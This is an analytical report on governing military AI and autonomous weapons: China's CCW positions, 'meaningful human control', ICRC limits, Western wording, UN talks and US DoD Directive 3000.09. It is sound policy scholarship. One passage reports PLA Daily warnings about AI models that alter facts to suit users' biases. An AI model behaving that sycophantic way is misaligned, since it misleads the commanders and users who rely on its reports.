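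China submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to the CCW's review conference in December 2021, followed by the working paper of July 2022. On its face, the working paper goes further than the 2018 announcement because it proposes to prohibit the weapons themselves. It also calls for countries to show more "self-restraint" in research and development. In November 2022, China gave the CCW's members another paper, on AI ethics, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2022).

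Since then China has attached a condition to its support for a treaty. Mako quotes a 2024 statement backing a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and another from October 2025 with the words "when the conditions are mature". China means that states should first agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. That is reasonable, but in a forum that works by consensus, China can help decide when the condition is met, and its own definition of the weapons is one of the things in dispute. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging action. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

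China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's members later that month, mentions neither the five traits nor a new binding instrument. It describes the CCW as the most appropriate forum and calls for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns. The omissions may mean little, because the paper covers China's whole record under the convention, including much on landmine clearance. Mako also saw no change in China's position by early 2026. The CCW's review conference of November 2026 postponed the decision on whether an instrument would be binding, so China has not yet had to show what conditions it would consider mature.

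The defence ministry became more vocal in 2026. On 11 March a journalist asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He replied that "human primacy" must be upheld in military AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The Pentagon had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its model for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, according to AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026).

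In the fuller English text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Jiang raised two objections that go beyond the working paper. He opposed "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and letting AI "excessively" affect decisions about war. The second objection would cover decision-support software, which the working paper leaves out because such software carries no warhead. Jiang did not explain how much influence is excessive.

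Chinese officials returned to the theme later in the year. In July Xi Jinping called for AI in general to remain always under human control, according to China Military Online's *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下*. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September that humans must always hold final decision-making power over military AI. The next day Jiang answered another question about the American military's use of AI by repeating that humans must lead and that weapons must always stay under human control and within international rules, according to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026).

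These phrases sound alike but would lead engineers to build different machines. If humans hold the final decision over every strike, a person has to approve each one. If humans only need to be able to suspend a weapon at any time, it may choose its own targets while a person watches. Fu did not specify whether he meant the decision to strike a target, to launch an operation or to go to war. Of these texts, only the working paper attempts to define human control, and it uses the weaker definition, in which a person must be able to intervene but need not approve each strike.

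### What military authors write for readers at home

Chinese military writers use the word "intelligentization" for the adoption of AI and related technology by the armed forces. It is the third phase of the PLA's modernisation, after mechanization and "informatization", which means the spread of information technology. The PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, so articles by its officers and researchers are the main public evidence. Kania observed in a 2020 Brookings paper that these writers tend to discuss "intelligentized weapons" rather than "autonomous weapons", which emphasizes how clever a weapon is rather than how much it does alone.

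*PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, has recently published several warnings against trusting AI too much. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), published on 3 December, credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition, but reserves for humans the understanding of complex situations, value judgements and final responsibility. A month earlier, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argued that AI has hidden uncertainty in every stage of command rather than removing it. In June, the newspaper warned about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, as Liu (2026) reported for the *South China Morning Post* in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

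The November argument is relevant to the case for war control, which relies partly on better sensors and networks. If the uncertainty has only moved to where leaders cannot see it, they may have less control than they think.

The PLA Daily article *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026) calls for flexible command, but only under centralised and unified command. It lists "dynamic authorisation" among the means, which suggests that commanders would adjust permissions as the fighting changes.

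None of these articles proposes that humans should merely supervise weapons that choose their own targets. Outside analysts attribute that preference to China. Kania judged in 2018 that the PLA had fewer "viscerally negative reactions" than others to a human on the loop. Mako thinks the working paper suits such supervision better than approval of each attack. His reading follows from the text, since a weapon that people can suspend at any time is close to the definition of a human on the loop. Kania's judgement was about attitudes, and she also argued the other way, that a military that hesitates to give its own officers much freedom is unlikely to give it to machines. She recalled a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

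*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps China's domestic debate across official, military and academic sources. It identifies three defining principles: the primacy of human control led by the Party, a preference for ethics based on national sovereignty over universal rules, and a deliberate use of ambiguity. It also finds that Chinese authors actively debate how to govern military AI, so the debate is not aimed only at foreign audiences.

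### Fifty-nine articles on what stands in the way

The best evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and future war, and focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The remaining 11 were by authors with other affiliations or none listed.

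The authors expect a great deal from AI, including a chance to overtake the United States, but most believe China is behind. They doubt they can trust current systems. Many complain that nobody can explain why a neural network recommends what it does, and some fear that humans may not be able to control such systems completely. Others warn that soldiers may rely too much on the software.

Some of the obstacles are specific to the PLA. It has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training weapons, and exercises are a poor substitute. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy report that some military data exists only on paper. Several authors want better testing standards, and some point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. That is a problem for the working paper's second class, because a country that calls a weapon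 reliable and lawful needs some way to check that it is.

Chinese writers also see a problem with communications, because jamming cuts the links to drones and it is hard to reach a vehicle under water at all. Some conclude that China should improve its networks, while others conclude that the machines need more autonomy so that they can carry on when the link fails. Giving them more autonomy conflicts with the diplomats' standard, because nobody can suspend a drone that keeps fighting while its link is down.

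Bresnick acknowledges that the articles are limited evidence. Many of the writers have no access to secret programmes, those who do could not write about them, and censorship may have removed the more candid articles. He does not claim that the writers influence the PLA. The articles also date from 2022 or before, and advances in AI have since made some of their complaints outdated, such as the claim that AI cannot reason beyond calculation. Better models alone do not solve the problems of jamming, missing combat data or testing.

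### Whether anyone joins war control to AI

Chinese authors connect AI with the danger of a war escalating out of control. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites believe that emerging technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and complicate "escalation control". Some write that losing control of an AI system could itself cause escalation. His sample probably overstates how common the concern is, because he searched for articles that paired AI with words such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and people who write about those subjects are bound to discuss escalation.

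A more recent *PLA Daily* commentary, *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (Xie 2026), warns that biased data may magnify strategic misjudgement and that out-of-control autonomous systems may escalate a conflict. Xie is at the Academy of Military Sciences, which produced the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*. In the working paper, China also wants military AI to help prevent unintended conflicts from escalating.

Neither Xie nor the working paper uses the term "war control" or refers to the doctrine. "Escalation control" is Bresnick's English summary, not a usual PLA term. These texts therefore show a shared worry. Outsiders who treat war control as China's doctrine for military AI are drawing an inference, however natural it looks.

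The inference is reasonable, because a weapon that nobody can call back is a defect under war control and also has the third unacceptable trait. But war control also requires that the person who can stop the weapon know what the leaders want. The working paper requires that some human be able to suspend the weapon, but it doesn't specify who that human is or how they learn what the leaders want.

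## Meaningful human control

China's diplomats ask only that somebody be able to suspend a weapon. The British campaigners who introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 wanted a person to know enough about each attack to judge it, to start it deliberately, and to be accountable for the results.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. In March 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

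The paper was a response to a 2011 doctrine note by Britain's Ministry of Defence. The note describes a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that from there "it would be only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. It considered this entirely legal, provided the system assessed the principles of humanitarian law properly. It expected the software to be difficult and expensive to develop, but thought the necessary AI would probably exist within 15 years.

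Meanwhile, ministers were telling Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 pointed out that somebody would set a few parameters for even the most autonomous weapon, and argued that this was clearly not enough. The government seemed to disagree. In a Commons debate that June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the minister repeated the promise and added that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters.

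Article 36 listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why the object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought.

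People soon began using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned about this omission. Some people meant control over weapon systems, others control over a weapon's critical functions, and others control over attacks. Campaigners also began to define the weapons by the phrase. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The scope of a ban on such weapons would therefore depend on what the phrase means.

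### Judgment, accountability and dignity

Supporters want to protect three things, and each argument faces a different objection.

Advocates of meaningful human control want a person to make the legal judgment. The advocacy group Article 36 argued that nobody can state exactly when civilian harm becomes "excessive" compared with military advantage. Lawyers and governments disagree about what counts as harm and what counts as advantage, and the law develops as people argue over it and choose to comply. In Article 36's view, handing those judgments to machines would change the nature of the law, even if the machines performed well. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. A civilian whose life a more accurate machine would save has reason to prefer Arkin's view. But his case is strongest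 for distinction, where a tester can count errors, and much weaker for proportionality, where people dispute what the right answer would have been.

In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the CCW's expert group that responsibility is only possible with meaningful human control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a machine's choices are its own, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine. Governments usually reply that the commander who launches a weapon is responsible for what it does. That works when the commander could have foreseen the result, but otherwise it blames someone who had no control over what happened.

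The argument from dignity is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. When campaigners launched their coalition in 2013, Thomas Nash of Article 36 said that giving a machine this power "crosses a fundamental moral line", IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, argued that year that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not hold power over human life. A sceptic can answer that an artillery crew never sees its victims either, and that someone killed by a shell is shown no more respect than someone killed by a drone. I don't expect either side to persuade the other, because better engineering cannot settle the question. The argument still matters for policy because anyone who accepts it will want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, not just improve them.

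### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, made the idea more concrete in a position it adopted in May 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to target people. States would regulate the rest through a combination of limits.

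These limits restrict what such weapons could encounter, because their users cannot choose each target. The software compares sensor readings with a general "target profile". As Article 36 (2024) noted in comments on a draft UN text, this means the user does not choose or know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will use force.

| Limit | What the ICRC recommends | An example for an armed patrol boat |
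|---|---|---|
| Targets | Objects that are military by nature | Warships, but not every vessel with a large radar |
| Duration, area and scale | Little enough for a person to judge the specific attack | Two hours in one marked stretch of sea and at most two shots |
| Situation | Places without civilians or civilian objects | No patrols in fishing grounds or shipping lanes |
| Supervision | Time to intervene and switch the weapon off | A watch officer with a working link |

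A hypothetical example shows why duration and area matter so much. Suppose that in each square kilometre, one civilian vehicle that resembles the target appears every ten hours. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours will come across about 100 of them, while one that searches ten square kilometres for one hour will come across about one. The commander who orders the first search takes a hundred times the risk with the same software. A cap on the number of shots limits the damage if the software turns out to be worse than expected.

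The limits have gained support at the UN. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW expert group's draft as of that December, calls on states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It also calls for a weapon that cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, and that people can deactivate in time or that can disable itself. The ban on targeting people has gained less support. The closest provision lists restricting the weapons to "military objects" among several measures that states "should" take.

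Limits reduce what can go wrong, but someone still has to use judgment in setting them. The patrol boat in the earlier example could have stayed within every limit in the table and still sunk the warship that its government wanted to spare. To prevent this, someone would have had to include the government's decision in the limits, for instance by removing that class of ship from the target list. A short patrol helps because the boat has to return for new orders before the old ones are badly out of date.

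### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if the process behind their action is their own and responds to reasons. Two drivers may take the same route on a day when no child appears, but only a driver who would have braked for a child has this control over the car.

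Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to whole systems of people, organisations and machines, and proposed two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons change, its behaviour should be able to change with them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

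Neither condition is about whether a person presses a button, and an example shows why. A lieutenant is looking for mobile rocket launchers. Software searches drone footage, draws a red box around any vehicle that resembles one and gives it a score. She has twenty seconds to press "approve" or "reject". The software marks a truck with a long rail folded along its back and gives it a score of 94. She approves, and a munition destroys the truck, which was a drilling rig on its way to dig a village well.

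Tracking fails because nothing in the system could respond to the reason to hold fire, which was that the truck was civilian. The software measured shape and heat, so it would have given the same score if the truck had carried an aid agency's name on its doors. The lieutenant could not have seen the name either, because the lieutenant's picture was too coarse to show it.

The tracing condition also fails, because the lieutenant, the engineers and the commander each lacked something it requires. The lieutenant took 94 to mean a 94% chance that this truck was a launcher, when it only measured how closely the truck resembled one. Nobody had told her that the training pictures contained no drilling rigs. The engineers knew this, but their customer had told them that analysts would use the software to sort old footage, so they had no reason to expect blame for a strike. Her commander accepted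 responsibility for strikes, but he could not have learned about the gap because the supplier kept its training data secret.

Article 36 (2015) had also told British members of parliament that control must mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. A July 2024 draft of the UN text reflected this by extending the description of autonomous weapons to systems that need only "nominal human input" after activation, and Article 36 welcomed the clause as a guard against loopholes. The December 2025 draft omits the clause and covers weapons that work "without intervention by a human operator", so a government could argue that the lieutenant's button takes her system out of the treaty.

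A weapon that doesn't need human approval for each shot may do better. Some warships, for example, carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. If the crew switches one on for a few minutes over empty sea, understands how it picks targets and accepts responsibility for it, the gun arguably meets both conditions. Almost the only reason to fire or hold fire in that setting is whether something is about to hit the ship, and the gun responds to that.

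The theory's weak point is the word "relevant", which does not settle whose reasons count when an operator, an admiral and a president want different things. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later proposed arranging reasons on a scale, from the immediate intention of the person at the controls to the distant plans behind it. On that version, the patrol boat failed to track its government's plan when it sank the ship, even though it tracked its operator's intention perfectly. The scale brings the theory close to the concerns of war control and shows where reasons conflict, but it does not determine which reasons should prevail.

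### British, French, Dutch and NATO wording

Western governments do not agree on meaningful human control. The United States rejects even the term "human control" and in March 2026 proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. China, by contrast, has told the expert group that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to Mako's post for the Lieber Institute. European governments and NATO use several formulas of their own.

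Ahead of the UN talks in 2017, **Britain** accepted that a working definition of "human control" was "an essential first step", as Article 36's *UK government* reported. Its 2022 defence AI strategy instead used a standard that varies with context. An annex called weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British campaigners welcomed the admission that there is a line but complained that the government had not said where it lies. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", since a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it. The annex also accepts that people may exercise control by setting a system's parameters beforehand, which Article 36 had rejected as insufficient in 2013.

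**France** concentrates on the chain of command. In 2021 its defence ethics committee said France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as those that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by a human commander. This class is small and resembles China's. The committee said France may use lethal weapons with some autonomy under certain conditions. For these, the main concern is that commanders keep control, so a French officer could accept a weapon whose operator never sees the individual target.

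The **Netherlands** also uses the phrase. Two bodies that advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs and international law argued in 2015 that people exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop", in which they choose the type of target, pick the weapon, estimate the civilian harm and decide to launch. The Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon assumes that nobody can stop the attack after launch. On this view, a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if no one can call it back, whereas China's definition requires the ability to suspend it. Article 36 would ask how much had changed between the planning and the strike.

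**NATO** avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The principles for responsible AI that its members adopted in 2021 call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", nearly the same wording as the Pentagon's AI principles from the year before. They also require that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. NATO's principles are weaker than Article 36's on individual attacks, but they apply to all military AI, so they would cover the program that drew the lieutenant's red box even if nobody classed it as a weapon.

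These governments can still work together. France and the Netherlands, together with Finland, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden, proposed the simpler alternative to China's ban at the 2022 talks. Their proposal would have outlawed only weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The UN draft's formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", looks like a similar compromise. It combines the British term "context-appropriate", the American term "judgement" and the campaigners' term "control".

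### From the General Assembly to the Review Conference

Supporters of a treaty do best where states vote by majority. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution urging the CCW's members to finish their draft with a view to negotiations. 156 states supported it, the United States and Russia opposed it, and China abstained. The United States had reversed its position, having supported a resolution on the subject in 2023. A year after the 2025 vote, the number in favour had risen, going by the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

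Such votes show that most governments are worried, but they are not binding, and a state can vote for a resolution without wanting a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the campaign's own monitoring team, distinguishes general support for a binding instrument from willingness to negotiate on the current text. By 4 September 2026, 130 states had at some point backed a binding instrument, but only 76 had said they would negotiate on the basis of the current text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members.

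That same day the expert group, chaired by the Netherlands, adopted its report by consensus. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, choose and attack a target with deadly results, without a human operator intervening. Before the adoption, the ICRC (2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and told states not to weaken it.

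The lawyer Aurel Sari thinks the wording hides disagreements. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he points out that earlier drafts referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which excluded equipment that a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The new wording may include such equipment. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and another machine may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Nobody can then list in advance what belongs to the weapon, or be sure what a state has to submit to a weapons review. Control is also a problem, because it is hard to say who is operating a system whose parts keep changing.

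Campaigners also objected to deletions from the drafts. Article 36 (2025) listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the core elements of control in the text at that time. Those words had gone by January 2026, and Human Rights Watch asked for their return in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). It also wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control, and would accept either "meaningful human control" or the draft's own formula. Even so, its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September text good enough to start negotiations.

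The Review Conference that November did not start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The conference gave the experts two years to draft an instrument, and states will decide its legal force later.

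Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports both reactions. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate does go somewhat further than the previous one, from 2023, under which the experts could only formulate "elements of an instrument". Now they are supposed to write the instrument. But both mandates leave open whether it will be binding, which was the question the conference had met to answer.

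### Whether so vague a phrase can bind anyone

Critics have objected almost from the start that the word "meaningful" does not specify how much a person must know or how long they must have to think. The law professor Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that the phrase attracted wide support partly because nobody had settled what it required. A government can endorse it, build a system that gives the operator little information or time, and still insist that she was in control. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in a 2015 primer for CNAS, warned against the opposite mistake of defining control so strictly that soldiers have hardly ever had it. A bomber crew over Germany in 1943, for example, knew far less about what it would hit than a modern drone operator does.

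The usual reply is that law often works through broad standards. Courts have long decided whether drivers took "reasonable" care without a statute listing every careless act. Humanitarian law already requires commanders to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm, and judges can give such words content. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. A fixed rule, such as a minimum of sixty seconds for each decision, would be easier to check, but it would be unworkable for a gun that has to stop a missile in ten seconds and too lenient for a strike on an apartment block.

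This reply convinces me that there should be a standard, but I am less convinced that a standard is enough on its own. "Reasonable care" became usable because courts heard thousands of cases and published their reasons. Few cases about the conduct of attacks reach a court, and governments conduct weapons reviews in private. An engineer who has to decide today what to put on the lieutenant's screen cannot wait for a judgment, and 128 governments that each interpret "meaningful" privately cannot be expected to arrive at the same meaning.

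The December 2025 draft sensibly states a general standard and then lists measures, including limits on time, area and targets. Some of the measures are vague, such as the requirements that people be able to anticipate effects "adequately" and deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner". But a limit on duration or on the number of engagements can be a number, which the draft leaves each state to choose, and an outsider with the right records could check whether an army had kept to it.

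## The United States standard of appropriate human judgment

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is about as vague as "meaningful human control", but it comes with an approval procedure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the standard, names the officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons and lists what they must check. The first version, in 2012, came months after an advisory board had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the January 2023 version reflects new technology, a changed security environment and the department's own reorganisation, but keeps the core of the earlier directive.

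The central rule requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires people using the weapons to take appropriate care and to obey the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. The glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "operating state", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

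### Who chooses the target

The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target, however clever the software is.

| Category | Who chooses the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects the individual target or a specific group of targets | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Autonomous | The weapon does, once someone has activated it | A drone that searches for radar transmitters and dives on them |
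| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon does, but an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches |

The semi-autonomous category is wide. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, decide when to fire and guide itself on the final approach, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets are selected. The drones Ukraine used to attack Russian airfields in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, would probably qualify. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, but onboard software could adjust a drone's course after the radio link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

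Some missiles start looking for their target only after launch, so the crew cannot be certain what the seeker will find. Under the directive, they are still semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a whole class of target is too broad. If a commander sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects its own targets and is therefore autonomous.

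Classification also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, which an outsider cannot tell by examining the hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. Under the directive, a weapon intended for both autonomous and semi-autonomous use needs the same approvals as any other autonomous weapon.

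Several things that can act by themselves are outside the directive altogether:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unarmed platforms
- munitions that are unguided, or that an operator guides by hand with a laser or a wire
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

DoD Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, which are arguably the oldest autonomous weapons in the US arsenal because they go off without an operator choosing the victim. But it covers non-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones, so in that respect it is broader than China's proposal at the UN.

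### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

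The process begins with the military service or agency that wants the weapon. It works out whether the weapon needs the review, and it can ask a working group of policy officials, lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers for advice. It then sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. The three officials have to verify the following:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
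|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training confirm that they can |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon is designed to finish within the time and area its users intend, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator | No separate check |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to them | No separate check |
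| Failure and tampering | The design keeps the likelihood and consequences of failure low | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training, and controls they can understand and use to switch functions on and off |
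| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and its responsible-AI plan | Deployment and use will follow both |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

If the officials refuse, the service may not develop or field the weapon. A later version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those the officials examined that the earlier approval no longer applies.

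Much work can take place before the two checkpoints at formal development and fielding. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and passed a preliminary design review. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but putting a prototype into operational use does.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously.
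2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The three exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, which means equipment rather than people. Any autonomous weapon intended to attack people therefore needs both approvals. The directive's text also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service gives the impression that they need both approvals. Exempt weapons must still meet the rule on human judgment and go through testing and legal review.

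The armed patrol boat in the earlier examples needs no senior review if it fires by itself only at drones and missiles coming towards it, and a watch officer can stop it. It needs both senior reviews if it searches for enemy warships and chooses which to sink.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the department to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

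Reviewers are supposed to check weapons that use AI against the department's responsible-AI plan, but the department has not finished that plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

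### Why "judgment", and why "appropriate"

The department's first directive came out the year before Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control", so the department did not originally choose its wording as an answer to campaigners. American officials have since had to explain why they prefer their own phrase.

The United States objects to "control" because the word suggests a person steering the weapon or approving each shot. The Congressional Research Service explains human judgment as broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who studies a stretch of sea, rules out the shipping lanes, sets a time limit and launches has exercised judgment, even though nobody touches the weapon afterwards. The Dutch advisers who wrote about a "wider loop" used similar reasoning but called the result meaningful human control, so the choice of term matters less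 than both sides sometimes imply.

The US government also argues that more manual control can make an attack worse. In a March 2018 white paper, it claimed that automated target identification and engagement can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Where that is true, a rule that returned the task to a tired operator with poor information would kill more civilians. But it has to be true of the particular weapon in the particular place. The directive's requirement for "judgment" does not guarantee that, but its tests are supposed to establish it.

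The word "appropriate" lets the standard vary. A second American white paper, from August 2018, describes it as a flexible term because there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every situation. The right level may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's military AI rules of November 2024 similarly call for "appropriate human oversight".

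The best argument for this flexibility comes from comparing two weapons. Suppose a warship detects five missiles 15 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second, so they will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only two before the missiles arrive. Her useful decision comes earlier, when she checks what else is in the sky and decides whether to switch the gun to automatic.

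Unlike the gun, a loitering munition may circle above a road for two hours, long enough for what the officer knew at launch to go out of date. Buses come and go, soldiers surrender, and a vehicle that was carrying rockets at noon may be carrying a family at one o'clock. The officer usually has time to look again before the weapon dives. A rule strict enough for the munition would make the gun useless, but relaxing it to suit the gun would allow the munition to attack on information that is two hours old.

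The comparison justifies a standard that varies, but it provides no way to set the level for a new weapon. Senior officials of the department that wants to use the weapon make that decision, and they have an obvious interest in finding their own arrangements appropriate. A defender can point out that these officials must verify a list of requirements, and that "meaningful human control" has no comparable list. Some of the requirements are quite concrete, such as that the weapon stop or request human input when it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area.

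Outsiders do not see how the officials apply the list. Pentagon officials declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The senior review could gradually settle what "appropriate" means, as courts did for "reasonable care", but only within the department.

### Whether the directive requires a human in the loop

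Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines weapons that attack without further human input and explains how to get them approved. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit such weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". The directive does not require a human "in the loop", and those words do not appear in it.

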